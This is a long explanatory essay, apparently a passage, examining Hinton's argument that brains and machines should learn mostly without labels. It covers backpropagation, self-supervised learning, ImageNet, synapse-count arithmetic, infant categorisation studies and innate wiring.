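# Geoffrey Hinton's case against learning from labelled data, and the problem of unsupervised learning

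## What does it mean to learn with or without labels?

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, is one of the founders of modern neural networks, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. For decades he has argued that people learn most of what they know about the world without anyone naming it for them, and that machines should learn that way too. But the networks that made the field famous in the early 2010s learned to recognise objects from photographs that people had labelled. A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as the word "cat" for a picture of a cat.

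### Weights, objectives and backpropagation

A neural network consists of simple computing units in layers. A photograph enters the bottom layer as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Each unit in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its output. The layer above does the same with those outputs, and so on up to the top, where there may be one unit for "cat", one for "dog" and one for "horse". Training changes only the weights. They start random, so at first the top units respond to cats and horses alike. After successful training, the "cat" unit has the highest output of the top units when the photograph shows a cat.

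Training needs an objective, a quantity to make as small or as large as possible. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used the squared difference between what the network puts out and what it ought to put out:

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Here y is the actual output of a top unit, d is the desired output, and the sum runs over all the top units and all the training examples. Each weight w then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

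Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

The gradient, ∂E/∂w, is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. The minus sign moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, and ε is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The hard part is finding that rate for every weight. In an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Hinton explained backpropagation by comparing it with a slower method that also works. The slower method changes one weight slightly, runs some examples through the network, keeps the change if the results improve, and goes on to the next weight. Backpropagation computes the effect of each change instead of trying it out. It runs the examples up through the layers to get the outputs, then carries the errors back down, one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find the rates for all the weights together. Hinton said this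 is a billion times faster in a network with a billion weights.

No one decides in advance what the units in the middle layers should stand for. The numbers they produce for an input are its representation, and the network's output depends on them. One network in the 1986 paper had to complete statements about two family trees, one English and one Italian, by naming the relative when given a person and a relationship. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained it on 100 of the 104 possible statements, and it completed the other four correctly. One of its middle units had come to separate the English from the Italians and another to mark a person's generation, although neither nationality nor generation was given in the input.

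### The same photographs, four kinds of training

Suppose someone has a folder of 100,000 animal photographs and wants a network to learn from them. The kinds of training differ in what the network receives besides the photographs.

In supervised learning, the network receives a label with every picture. It produces a score for each possible name, and the objective measures how far those scores are from the right answer. The label can also be a quantity, such as an animal's weight in kilograms. The glossary in *Architects of Intelligence* put supervised learning at perhaps 95 percent of practical applications in 2018.

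In reinforcement learning, the network receives only a reward after it acts. If it outputs "dog" for a photograph of a fox, it scores zero, but the score doesn't reveal that the right answer was "fox". In the lecture course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky describe the reward as an occasional single number, often so delayed that it is hard to tell which action earned it.

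In unsupervised learning the network receives only the photographs. Hinton concedes in the same lectures that "it is hard to say what the aim of unsupervised learning is". The network might sort the pictures into clusters, or reduce each one to a few numbers. It might fit a generative model, which assigns probabilities to possible pictures or produces new ones. The first aim on Hinton's slides is to create a representation that makes later supervised or reinforcement learning easier. His example is depth perception, which uses the small differences between the images in the two eyes to work out how far away a surface is. Learning to use those differences through reinforcement alone could mean stubbing a toe thousands of times.

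Self-supervised learning gives this vague task a definite objective by hiding part of the data and training the network to predict it from the rest. A program can remove the colour from each animal photograph and train the network to restore it, turn the photograph on its side and train the network to output the angle, or blank out a patch for the network to fill in. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025), a survey of such methods, defines them as those whose training signal comes from the data itself. Because the program still has the original photograph, it can get the right answer in every case without a person writing it down.

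### Backpropagation does not need labels

The formula for the error is the same wherever the desired output d comes from. In supervised learning, a person supplies it. An autoencoder is a network for which d is the input itself, so it has to reproduce at the top the picture that went in at the bottom. Copying would be trivial if all the layers were wide, so the designer makes one in the middle very narrow. The lower half, the encoder, must compress the picture into a few numbers, and the upper half, the decoder, must rebuild it from them.

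Hinton and Salakhutdinov (2006), in *Reducing the Dimensionality of Data with Neural Networks*, trained a deep autoencoder with a middle layer of only six units on 20,000 artificial images of curves, each 784 pixels. It reconstructed 10,000 new images almost perfectly. The program that drew the curves had defined each one by the six coordinates of three points in the plane, and the network learned its own six-number code from the images alone. The final training used backpropagation, which sent the reconstruction error back through the decoder and then the encoder. This worked only from well-chosen starting weights, which came from a different procedure. Recent methods also compute an error without labels and use backpropagation to reduce it. For example, the training code that Scardecchia reproduces for DINO, a method that learns from unlabelled images, computes its error from two altered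 versions of one photograph and then calls backpropagation in the ordinary way.

A network can also learn from labels without backpropagation. Hinton and colleagues teach their students a rule for recognising handwritten digits with a network that has no middle layers. After each example, the rule strengthens the weights from the inked pixels to the correct digit and weakens the weights from those pixels to whichever digit the network picked. This is supervised learning, but no error travels back through any layers. The method is too weak for real handwriting because it amounts to learning one rigid template per digit.

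*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* lists three separate design choices: the objective, the rule for updating the weights, and the arrangement of the units. Labels are used in the objective, and backpropagation is part of the updating rule. Hinton has cast doubt on both, including in a 2017 interview with the news site Axios, but an argument against one does not count against the other. Rumelhart and colleagues already expressed doubt about backpropagation in 1986, when it became famous, writing that their procedure, as it stood, was not a plausible model of how brains learn.

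### Predicting what comes next

When Ford asked whether deep learning still depended on labelled data, Hinton replied that it was not always clear what counted as labelled. Learning from a photograph labelled "cat" is clearly supervised, because someone has to add the word, while building representations from a pile of unlabelled photographs is clearly unsupervised. But suppose the photographs are successive frames of a film, and the network must predict the next frame. That frame serves as a label because it shows whether the prediction was right, as does the next word in a passage of text. Yet, as Hinton told Ford, "I didn't need an extra label over and above the data". He placed this kind of learning between learning with labels and learning without them, and pointed out that supervised learning algorithms work on it unchanged.

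Other researchers disagree about whether self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning. Altaheri, Karray and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning*, treat it as separate from both supervised and unsupervised learning. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, call it a form of unsupervised learning, note that the distinction is informal, and use "unsupervised" to mean without labels from human annotators. Their usage is better for judging Hinton's case, which depends on whether people have to supply answers. From here on, unsupervised learning means learning from data to which nobody added labels, and self-supervised learning is the part of it in which one piece of the data serves as the answer for another. Next-frame prediction and the next-word training of language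 models fall under both terms.

Captions are hard to classify as labelled or unlabelled data. A photograph from the web may come with a sentence that its owner wrote for other people rather than for a machine. Scardecchia counts training on such pairs as weakly supervised and distinguishes it from methods that use images alone. That seems right, because a person still added the sentence to the picture.

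### ImageNet and the price of a label

Most of the evidence on label-free vision comes from one collection of photographs, ImageNet. Its categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. By August 2014 ImageNet held 14.2 million labelled images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Hardt and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that researchers who write "ImageNet" usually mean the smaller set used in the 2012 round of an annual competition, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories. These categories include 120 breeds of dog. A further 50,000 photographs are used to check results.

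According to ImageNet's own slides (2017), its creators began by estimating how long it would take to check 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories. With about three people checking every picture, the total work would equal about 19 years of nonstop checking by one person at two pictures a second. They turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where about 49,000 workers from 167 countries checked the pictures between 2007 and 2010.

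The workers only had to check labels that had already been proposed. The builders typed each category and its synonyms into image search engines, in several languages, and collected the results. A worker then saw a batch of these pictures beside a definition of the category and picked out the ones that fit. Because people make mistakes and disagree, several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes depended on the category. Russakovsky and colleagues report that a reliable verdict on a Burmese cat might take five people, while a plain "cat" took far fewer. The labels were accurate. When the team checked 1,500 of the competition's test photographs by hand, they found five wrong labels. But this process gave each photograph only one label. Drawing a box to show where the animal is takes a worker much longer, and only about 40 percent of the training photographs have such boxes.

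A network that trains on ImageNet without the labels still benefits from curation, the work people did to select the photographs. Kaiming He and colleagues note that these photographs are spread evenly over the categories and mostly show one object in a typical view, which is not true of pictures picked at random from the internet.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and linear evaluation

The usual way to train with fewer labels is to split training into two stages. The first, pretraining, is long and broad, usually uses unlabelled data, and gives the network a general representation. The second, fine-tuning, is shorter and adapts the network to a particular task, often with a modest number of labels. Hinton and Salakhutdinov did this for handwritten digits in 2006, and wrote that the labels served "only to slightly adjust the weights" that pretraining had found. Pretraining can also use labels.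 For years, computer vision researchers commonly pretrained networks on ImageNet with its labels and then fine-tuned them for something else, such as finding pedestrians in street scenes. This was the standard that label-free methods had to meet.

Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it is hard to tell which stage of training produced the result. Linear evaluation avoids this problem by freezing the representation. In the notation of Altaheri and colleagues, slightly simplified, f is the pretrained network, g is a new part placed on top of it, x is a photograph and y is its label. Both procedures minimize the error between g(f(x)) and y. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of both f and g, whereas linear evaluation adjusts only those of g and restricts g to a single layer.

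He and colleagues followed this protocol on ImageNet. They pretrained a network on the 1.28 million photographs without the labels, froze it, and then used the labels to train a one-layer classifier on its output. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of the 50,000 checking photographs for which the classifier's first choice was correct. A single layer can only weight the numbers it receives and add them up, so if it can tell a Burmese cat from a Siamese, the pretrained network must already represent the difference in a simple form. The labels contribute to this score only by attaching names to distinctions that the network learned without them.

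Linear evaluation favours some methods over others, because it underrates representations that contain the information a task needs in a form too complex for one layer to extract. For example, Scardecchia reports that networks trained to reconstruct missing or damaged parts of an image usually need full fine-tuning before they can compete with networks trained to tell images apart.

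## What did Hinton say against labelled data, and what did he mean?

### The Axios interview of September 2017

Hinton's doubts became famous through a conversation with Steve LeVine of the news site Axios at an AI conference in Toronto on 13 September 2017. Hinton said he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the method behind most of AI's recent advances, and added, "My view is throw it all away and start again." Slashdot's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer Says We Need To Start Over* (2017) reprinted the opening of LeVine's article two days later. According to LeVine, other scientists at the conference thought backpropagation still had a core role in AI's future. Hinton quoted Max Planck's line that science progresses one funeral at a time, and said the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said".

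In the same conversation, Hinton told LeVine, "We clearly don't need all the labeled data." By "we" he seems to have meant people. That remark is separate from his doubt about backpropagation, but the Axios article made the two hard to tell apart. In the blog post *What Neural Nets Really Are*, Briggs argues that neural networks can never be intelligent and quotes LeVine's explanation that in backpropagation "labels or 'weights' are used to represent a photo or voice". A reader who thinks labels and weights are the same thing will conclude that backpropagation needs labels.

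Hinton may have added to the confusion himself. In the passage Briggs quotes, LeVine writes about networks becoming intelligent on their own, which he equates with unsupervised learning. He then quotes Hinton as saying, "I suspect that means getting rid of back-propagation." Only that comment is in Hinton's words, so we can't be sure what he meant by "that". If he meant any learning without labels, he was contradicting his own work with Salakhutdinov on autoencoders. The comment makes more sense if he was talking about learning the way the brain does.

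Readers merged the two questions anyway. An anonymous Slashdot commenter called backpropagation a form of supervised learning "where you have to know the desired output", and guessed that Hinton wanted an unsupervised method that was as efficient. In *Challenging the Field* (2017), an article from Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, Sharon Gaudin explained backpropagation using the example of a network that is shown hundreds of pictures of cats and other animals. She wrote that the problem is that "someone has to feed it all of that information", which is a fair complaint about labelled pictures but not about backpropagation.

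The professors Gaudin interviewed mostly welcomed the challenge. Jacob Whitehill, who taught a class in deep learning, predicted that a robot able to joke and hold involved conversations would require "a more fundamental shift away from back-propagation". He was wrong about conversation, since today's language models learn by backpropagation. Joseph Beck wondered whether Hinton had raised the subject because he was working on a replacement. In two emails, Hinton declined to say whether he was.

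Hinton also said in 2017, "I think the way we're doing computer vision is just wrong," in a profile reposted by HITB as *Google’s AI Wizard Unveils a New Twist on Neural Networks*. He was objecting to how the network's units were arranged, and was proposing an alternative called capsules. That year he publicly doubted the labels, the learning rule and the design of the network, and reports unsurprisingly conflated the three.

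### His correction in 2018

Ford asked Hinton the following year what he had meant by throwing backpropagation out. Hinton replied that Axios had not properly reported the context. He had been talking about how to understand the brain, and there was now some reason to believe the brain might not use backpropagation. If it doesn't, he said, whatever it does use "would be an interesting candidate for artificial systems". But he called backpropagation the mainstay of all successful deep learning and said it "would be crazy" to stop using it.

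These are considered words, because Ford let everyone he interviewed revise and expand the transcript. They fit Hinton's remark about labels, which was about people, but fit the rest of the Axios interview less well. "Start again" and the hope for a suspicious graduate student sound like advice to researchers who build machines. LeVine also reported Hinton as saying that real progress would probably require entirely new methods. Hinton most likely wanted somebody to look for an alternative while everyone else carried on with backpropagation. He later proposed one himself, the forward-forward algorithm.

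The correction did not change his view of labels. He told Ford that making them is "hard work". When Ford said that a child learns mostly by wandering around, in a very unsupervised way, Hinton described the wandering as prediction, in which the child keeps guessing what will happen next and then sees whether the guess was right.

Ford pressed Hinton on whether a general form of unsupervised learning was one of the main obstacles left. Hinton said yes, but repeated that existing algorithms can already learn by predicting what happens next. He accepted that the general problem was open, yet thought an important part of it needed no new learning algorithm, which is nearly the opposite of the Axios headline.

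### Second thoughts about the 1980s

In May 2019 Hinton told Nicholas Thompson, then the editor of *Wired*, that one of the big disappointments of the 1980s was that researchers could not train networks with many middle layers, except on fairly simple tasks such as recognising handwriting (extract reproduced on the blog New Savanna, 2019). At the time he thought the labels were the cause. Around 2005 he found a way to train deep networks without labels. The first layer learned features that explained the pixels, and the network's designers could then build further layers on top of those features.

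By 2019 he thought he had misdiagnosed the failure. He told Thompson that the main problem had been scale, although he still believed that most learning uses no labels. In an interview with Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he recalled that early networks could read postal codes, and at one point read the amounts on about a tenth of North American cheques, but could not learn to recognise a bird that might be a distant seagull or an ostrich close up. He said it was embarrassing to insist that a thousand times more data and computing power might help, when the networks needed about a million times more of each.

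This admission removes one of his old arguments. If networks trained on labelled data had failed because of the labels, that would have been evidence for another way of learning. But much the same kind of training succeeded when researchers did it on a larger scale, so the failure in the 1980s is not evidence for or against labels.

In an interview for the podcast *Eye on AI*, published in January 2021, Hinton said, "I don't really believe in supervised learning." He was probably expressing a view about how brains learn and where research should go. By then he had helped to develop SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. He can hardly have meant that supervised learning fails, since two of his students had used it to win the ImageNet competition in 2012, cutting the error rate of the best rival systems nearly in half.

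Hinton said in *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020) that neural networks were surprisingly good at learning from rather little data with a huge number of parameters, "but people are even better". He expected further progress to need both a massive increase in scale and "quite a few conceptual breakthroughs".

### Why he came to think digital networks learn better

Hinton changed his view of how brains compare with machines in early 2023. He told the *Guardian* that spring that he had spent his career trying to make computers learn a little like the brain does, and had realised only "very recently" that the big models "are actually much better than the brain". *Fortune* (2023) reported the remark in May, after he had left Google. He was more cautious in an interview with *The New Yorker*, saying that digital intelligences "might already be as good as us" and that they were much better at passing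 knowledge to one another.

He explained the reason to Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast series that was new in February 2026 (Smith, *Demystifying Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, 26 February 2026). Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one network. Each copy reads different documents and computes a gradient from them. The copies pool these gradients and all make the same change to their weights, so they stay identical and each learns from what the other 999 read. They can repeat this exchange any number of times.

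People cannot share knowledge this way. They can only tell each other things, and Hinton estimates that a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits. Copies of a network with a trillion weights share something like a trillion bits in each exchange, about ten billion times as much. This does not mean they learn ten billion times as much, because a gradient may contain a lot of redundant or useless information.

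Much of this reasoning was already in the 2018 interview. Hinton told Ford that he could not use another person's connection strengths even if he had them, because no two brains have exactly the same network. He also predicted that advanced AI would consist of communities of systems, since a community can process far more data than any one member. In 2023 he added the conclusion that the machines might outdo the brain as a result. The argument does not depend on labels, because copies can pool gradients whether they are learning from labelled photographs or from plain text.

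The argument also doesn't show that a machine gets more out of each experience. In October 2025 Hinton told Mounk that the largest language models have about a trillion connections and learn from trillions of examples. A brain has about a hundred trillion connections, but a life lasts only about two billion seconds. Backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of experience into relatively few connections. The brain has the reverse problem of little experience and many connections, and Hinton thinks it may use a different algorithm for that reason. If so, the brain's way of learning may be faster. His 2020 statement that people do better with little data is therefore compatible with his later view that machines, taken together, can learn far more.

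For the practical problem of running out of data, though, Hinton told Mounk that having machines generate their own data was more promising at present than copying the brain. His example was AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. One of its networks evaluates positions and another suggests moves. The program plays out what might follow a suggested move, and if the move keeps leading to defeat, it adjusts the network that suggested it. Nobody has to label the moves as good or bad. Hinton thought that language models were already doing something similar when they reason, and could correct their first intuitions by checking where those intuitions lead.

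### Four separate claims

In these interviews, Hinton makes four claims: that brains learn mostly without labels, that machines would do better to learn that way too, that the brain may not use backpropagation, and that machines should stop using it. He has held some of these more firmly than others.

Hinton's most consistent claim is that the brain does not depend on labels. He made it to Axios in 2017 and again to Thompson in 2019, and he has not withdrawn it. But he told Ford that people do not extract most of their knowledge from raw data themselves. Other people did that work over many years, then supplied "training experiences" that let the learner reach the same understanding more quickly. Hinton described this teaching as giving examples of inputs and outputs, which is close to the definition of supervised learning.

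The two statements can both be true if they are about different kinds of knowledge. A child may learn without labels what a solid object is or how far away a table is, and learn arithmetic from a teacher's worked examples. Hinton did not make this distinction in the interview. Without it, "most learning uses no labels" is too broad, because its truth depends on whether one counts everything the senses pick up or only what a person could state.

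Hinton has changed his mind most about whether machines would do better without labels. In the 1980s he thought labels were holding neural networks back, but by 2019 he had accepted that the main problem was something else. In 2025 he told Mounk that the labelled images of ImageNet were "crucial" for computer vision. He contrasted this with language. Researchers who wanted a network to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones needed people to label the reviews by hand, but a network that predicts the next word can learn from trillions of examples without labellers.

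The remaining argument is that labels take human work, so a method that doesn't need them can use far more data. This is a good reason to prefer unlabelled data wherever such a method works, whether or not it resembles the brain. It is also a more modest claim than Hinton's original view, because it allows labels to be the better choice where people can provide enough of them.

Hinton has consistently expressed doubt about whether the brain uses backpropagation, without claiming to know. He was already doubtful in 1986, and in 2018 he told Ford that "we don't know for sure". By 2025 he was saying that how similar the brain's learning is to that of language models is probably the most important question in neuroscience. He believes the two are quite similar at an abstract level, and that the brain probably also has some way of finding out whether to strengthen or weaken each connection. Researchers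 have proposed many theories of how the cortex, the newer part of the brain, might do this, but Hinton told Mounk that none of them works really well.

The press made Hinton famous for claiming that machines should abandon backpropagation, a claim he denied. He had once believed something like it. He told Mitchell that in the early 1980s he considered backpropagation "a silly idea" compared with Boltzmann machines, a kind of network he was developing. He thought so little of it that he withdrew as an author of a set of books mainly about it, which he now calls a mistake. He told Ford that when he tested the two methods against each other in 1984, backpropagation worked much better. Looking back with Mitchell on the decades before neural networks had enough data and fast enough computers, he said that "basically backprop was the way to do it".

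## Does the brain learn mostly without labels?

Hinton bases his claim that the brain does not depend on labels partly on arithmetic and partly on what children can do before they know any words. The evidence from children is stronger, though less well known.

### The counting argument

Hinton gave the best-known version of the arithmetic in a question-and-answer session on Reddit in November 2014. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a person lives for only about 10⁹ seconds, so people have far more parameters than data. He concluded that they must do a lot of unsupervised learning, because perceptual input, including the sense of where one's own limbs are, is "the only place we can get 10⁵ dimensions of constraint per second". The argument can be set out in four steps:

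1. Experience has to set the strengths of about 10¹⁴ synapses.
2. A life lasts one to two billion seconds, so experience has to set 50,000 to 100,000 synapses every second.
3. Labels come too rarely, and contain too little information, to do this. The senses are the only richer source.
4. The brain must therefore learn mostly from what it senses, without labels.

The first number is a standard estimate. *Unsupervised representation learning with Hebbian synaptic and structural plasticity* (2024) and *Neocortical plasticity* (2019) both give it for the neocortex alone, the brain's layered outer sheet. Hinton has also used smaller counts for parts of the brain, putting the perceptual systems at about 10¹³ synapses in *What kind of a graphical model is the brain?* (2005) and object recognition at about a trillion in *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*. Even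 a trillion synapses, spread over two billion seconds, would be 500 a second.

The third step depends on how much a label tells the learner. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely classes carries log₂ N bits, so for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

All 1.28 million training labels together contain about 13 million bits, or less than two megabytes. Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues call this the "label poverty problem" in *Does the Brain do Inverse Graphics?*. They also point out that a million images is only about a week of seeing, if the eyes settle on four things a second for 12 hours a day. If somebody named one of 1,000 objects for a child every second for a billion seconds, which is far more naming than any real child hears, the names would add up to 10¹⁰ bits, or one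 bit for every 10,000 synapses.

In 2016, Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, compared the kinds of learning to a cake. Zador's *Critique of Pure Learning* quotes him as saying that unsupervised learning is the bulk of the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. In his slides, LeCun estimated how much feedback a machine gets from each example. A reward provides a few bits, and only for some examples. A label or other human-supplied answer provides between 10 and 10,000 bits. Predicting part of the input, such as the next frame of a video, provides millions of bits, because the machine can be wrong about every pixel.

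A large share of those millions of raw bits is redundant, which leaves less to learn. Neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour, and each frame of a film mostly repeats the one before it.

### More connections than data

If most sensory input is redundant, the same arithmetic can also count against learning from unlabelled experience. *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience* (2020) uses an estimate that the eyes can take in at most 10⁷ bits a second and the ears 10⁵. It assumes that a hundredth of this is useful and that specifying every synapse takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ bits. Taking in that much useful information would then take 133 years, or about 13 years if a tenth of the input were useful. Nobody knows the right fraction, so if experience had to set every synapse, the senses might not provide enough information either.

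Hinton has himself given good evidence that data do not have to determine the strength of each connection. He told the psychologist Stephen Hanson, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), that he had trained a network with roughly the brain's ratio of connections to examples. A person's eyes settle on something perhaps 10 billion times in a life. If each fixation counts as one training example, the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses come to 10,000 per example. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so a network with the same ratio needs roughly half a billion weights. Hinton trained a network of that size by backpropagation, "with a few tricks", and it worked.

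This network learned from 60,000 labels. Choosing one of ten digits takes about 3.3 bits, so the labels contain about 200,000 bits in total, or one bit for every 2,500 weights. That is only four times the imaginary child's one bit per 10,000 synapses. If a learner needed enough label information to set each weight, the digit network should have failed completely.

The network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012 also had more weights than bits of labels, with about 60 million weights and 13 million bits. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) that ten bits per image were too few to learn so many weights without considerable overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new ones. They reduced overfitting by altering the training photographs and by switching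 off random units during training, a technique called dropout. With these methods, the labels were enough to train the winning network.

Hinton's explanation for the digit network is that it soon makes no mistakes on the training images, and its weights stop changing once there is no error left. A network this large can memorise answers assigned at random, so it doesn't have to find the real pattern, yet it usually does when there is one. Hinton calls this "very weird". He presumes that a network can fit data more easily by using real regularities than by combining many coincidences. The brain may have its own protection against overfitting. In *Adapting ideas from neuroscience for AI*, an interview for the technology publisher O'Reilly, he mentioned a theory that nerve cells send all-or-nothing spikes because they "want to be noisy", and that noise would have the same effect as dropout.

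So the count supports the conclusion that labels cannot be the main source of whatever detailed information the brain contains, but not the stronger conclusion that labels would be insufficient to train a brain. How much detailed information the brain contains is unknown, and it cannot be inferred from the number of synapses. *Towards Machine Intelligence* (Rocki, 2016) uses the same figures to calculate that the brain has room to store 10⁵ bits for every second of life, but the brain may not store that much.

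### Telling cows from sheep

Hinton's other argument is about how children learn. In the *Eye on AI* interview, transcribed in Synced's *Geoffrey Hinton Discusses His Latest Research and the Future of AI*, he said that a small child learns to recognise cows and sheep by itself. Its mother has to tell it which ones are called cows, but she does not teach it how the two animals differ. When she names them, he said, "you're just learning what things you can already recognize are called". Linear evaluation divides learning in the same way, since a network first learns features without labels, and labels are then used only to train a linear classifier on those features.

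This would explain why people need so few examples when someone teaches them a word. At a panel held by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hinton criticised comparisons between a neural network that starts from nothing and an MIT undergraduate, who can learn from little data but has about twenty years of experience to draw on.

If Hinton is right, infants should be able to group animals by kind before they understand any names. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories by 3-month-old and 4-month-old infants*, tested this with photographs. Infants saw 12 different cats, two at a time, in six trials of 15 seconds each. The experimenters then showed them a new cat next to an animal of another kind. Infants tend to look longer at what is new to them, so if they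 looked longer at a dog than at the new cat, they must have treated the cat as the same kind of animal they had already seen.

After infants saw photographs of cats for 90 seconds, their idea of a cat excluded both birds and dogs, but 90 seconds of dogs left them with an idea of a dog that excluded only birds. French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization by 3- to 4-Month-Old Infants*, attributed the difference to the photographs. The dogs varied so much that most of the cats fell within their range, while many of the dogs fell outside the range of the cats. An autoencoder trained without labels on measurements of the animals made the same mistake as the infants. When the researchers chose new photographs in which the cats varied more than the dogs, the infants' mistake reversed, and their idea of a cat included dogs.

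These experiments show that infants can form a category from sight alone in a minute and a half, but not how much they do this at home, where they don't see animals in a series of clear photographs. Brain scans give some idea of the categories infants already have before such experiments. O'Doherty and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months of age*, scanned 130 awake two-month-olds while they looked at pictures from 12 categories. Activity in the part of the brain that adults use to recognise objects already differed in pattern between categories. Two-month-olds know no nouns, so names cannot have produced these differences.

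Words may still help with categories earlier than the cow-and-sheep story suggests. Ferry, Hespos and Waxman (2010), in *Categorization in 3- and 4-Month-Old Infants*, showed infants eight pictures of either different dinosaurs or different fish. Some infants heard a phrase containing a made-up name with each picture, while others heard a series of tones. When tested afterwards, only the infants who had heard the phrases showed signs of having formed the category. They cannot have understood the made-up name, but hearing speech with each picture seems to have helped them notice what the pictures had in common.

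Hinton's account can include spoken names, because he treats the link between a name and a thing as one more correlation in what the senses receive. A child who hears "cow" whenever a cow appears can learn that the sound and the sight go together, just as it learns that the sight goes with mooing. The network in his 2005 paper similarly learns a generative model of both the image and its label, so the label is part of the data it models. The word a child hears is still a label in the ordinary sense, since a parent chose to supply it, but on Hinton's account the brain needs no separate method of learning to use it.

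### How much is innate?

An ability that appears by the age of two months might require little learning of any kind. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, agrees with Hinton that people do not learn mainly from labels. Even naming an object every second for a year would provide only about 30 million examples. But Zador does not think unsupervised learning accounts for the rest. He thinks "the brain comes mostly prepackaged", and that animals learn quickly mainly because evolution has already built in most of what they need.

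Many of his examples come from animals that had no chance to learn the behaviour. A rescued beaver builds dams without having watched its parents build them. The biologist Hopi Hoekstra had mice of two related species raise each other's young, and the young still dug burrows typical of their own species. Rat pups two and a half weeks old already have a rough internal map of space when they first explore outside the nest.

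The usual reply is that the genome is too small to specify the brain's wiring. Human DNA has about three billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair can be one of four kinds, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome contains about six billion bits, or one for every 17,000 synapses in the brain. A full wiring diagram needs more than one bit per synapse, because it must specify which of about 10¹¹ neurons each connection leads to. Zador puts the total at about 10¹⁵ bits. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so its genome of roughly 100 million bits could list every connection.

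In 2005 Hinton made the related argument that natural selection gains information very slowly, because each animal provides only a single number, its fitness. His "bet" was that evolution's main contribution was a learning algorithm. He wrote that this algorithm can use millions of bits a second from the senses, and can therefore search more possibilities in one lifetime than evolution could in its whole history.

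The genome-size reply shows that genes cannot list 10¹⁴ synapses one by one. They could still contain short rules that generate a useful brain, and Zador thinks they do. He and Alex Koulakov tested the idea with a small network that acts as a genome for a larger one. The small network takes the identity codes of two units in the larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the larger network on a task, compressed its weights into the small one, used the small one to generate new starting weights, and repeated the process.

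Zador and Koulakov could compress a network's weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The regenerated networks performed well before any further training, and almost perfectly on the digits. For the video game *Beam Rider*, 9,994 numbers were enough to generate 3,295,915 weights, and performance remained good even at 3,600-fold compression. A human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring much further, by a factor of more than 100,000. The experiments also don't show that natural selection could find rules that generate good weights. For the digits and photographs, Zador and Koulakov found good weights by training on labelled images, which gives much more informative feedback than an animal's fitness does.

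Still, the reply based on genome size has the same weakness as Hinton's original count, because both assume that something must specify each synapse separately. If half a billion weights can work well after training on 200,000 bits of labels, six billion bits of DNA might also account for much of the brain's wiring.

If Zador is right, infants do less unsupervised learning than Hinton supposes, but they do not learn more from labels. A beaver, for example, can inherit the ability to build a dam, so it does not need labelled examples.

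### Label-free networks and the visual cortex

Neuroscientists can look for evidence of how the brain learned by comparing it with artificial neural networks that learned in different ways. They mostly do this with the ventral stream, a series of brain areas for recognising things by sight. It starts with V1, where many cells respond to edges, continues through V4, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where the pattern of activity indicates which object is in view.

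To compare a network with the brain, researchers often record from neurons in a monkey while it looks at a set of pictures, then run the same pictures through the network. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of the network's units that predicts how strongly the neuron fires, and they test the prediction on pictures left out of the fitting. Because a neuron's response varies even when the monkey sees the same picture twice, they usually give the score as a share of the variation that any model could explain. A second method compares which pictures produce similar responses in the brain and in the network. If the brain responds to a chair and a table in nearly the same way, and to a face very differently, a good model should do the same.

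In 2014 this kind of evidence favoured labels. Yamins, Hong and colleagues found, in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, that a network designed to categorise objects accurately explained 48.5 percent of the explainable variation in IT. The same year, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte compared 37 models with human and monkey IT and used their conclusion as the title, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. However, the unsupervised models of the time were also poor at recognising objects, so the labels may not explain the difference.

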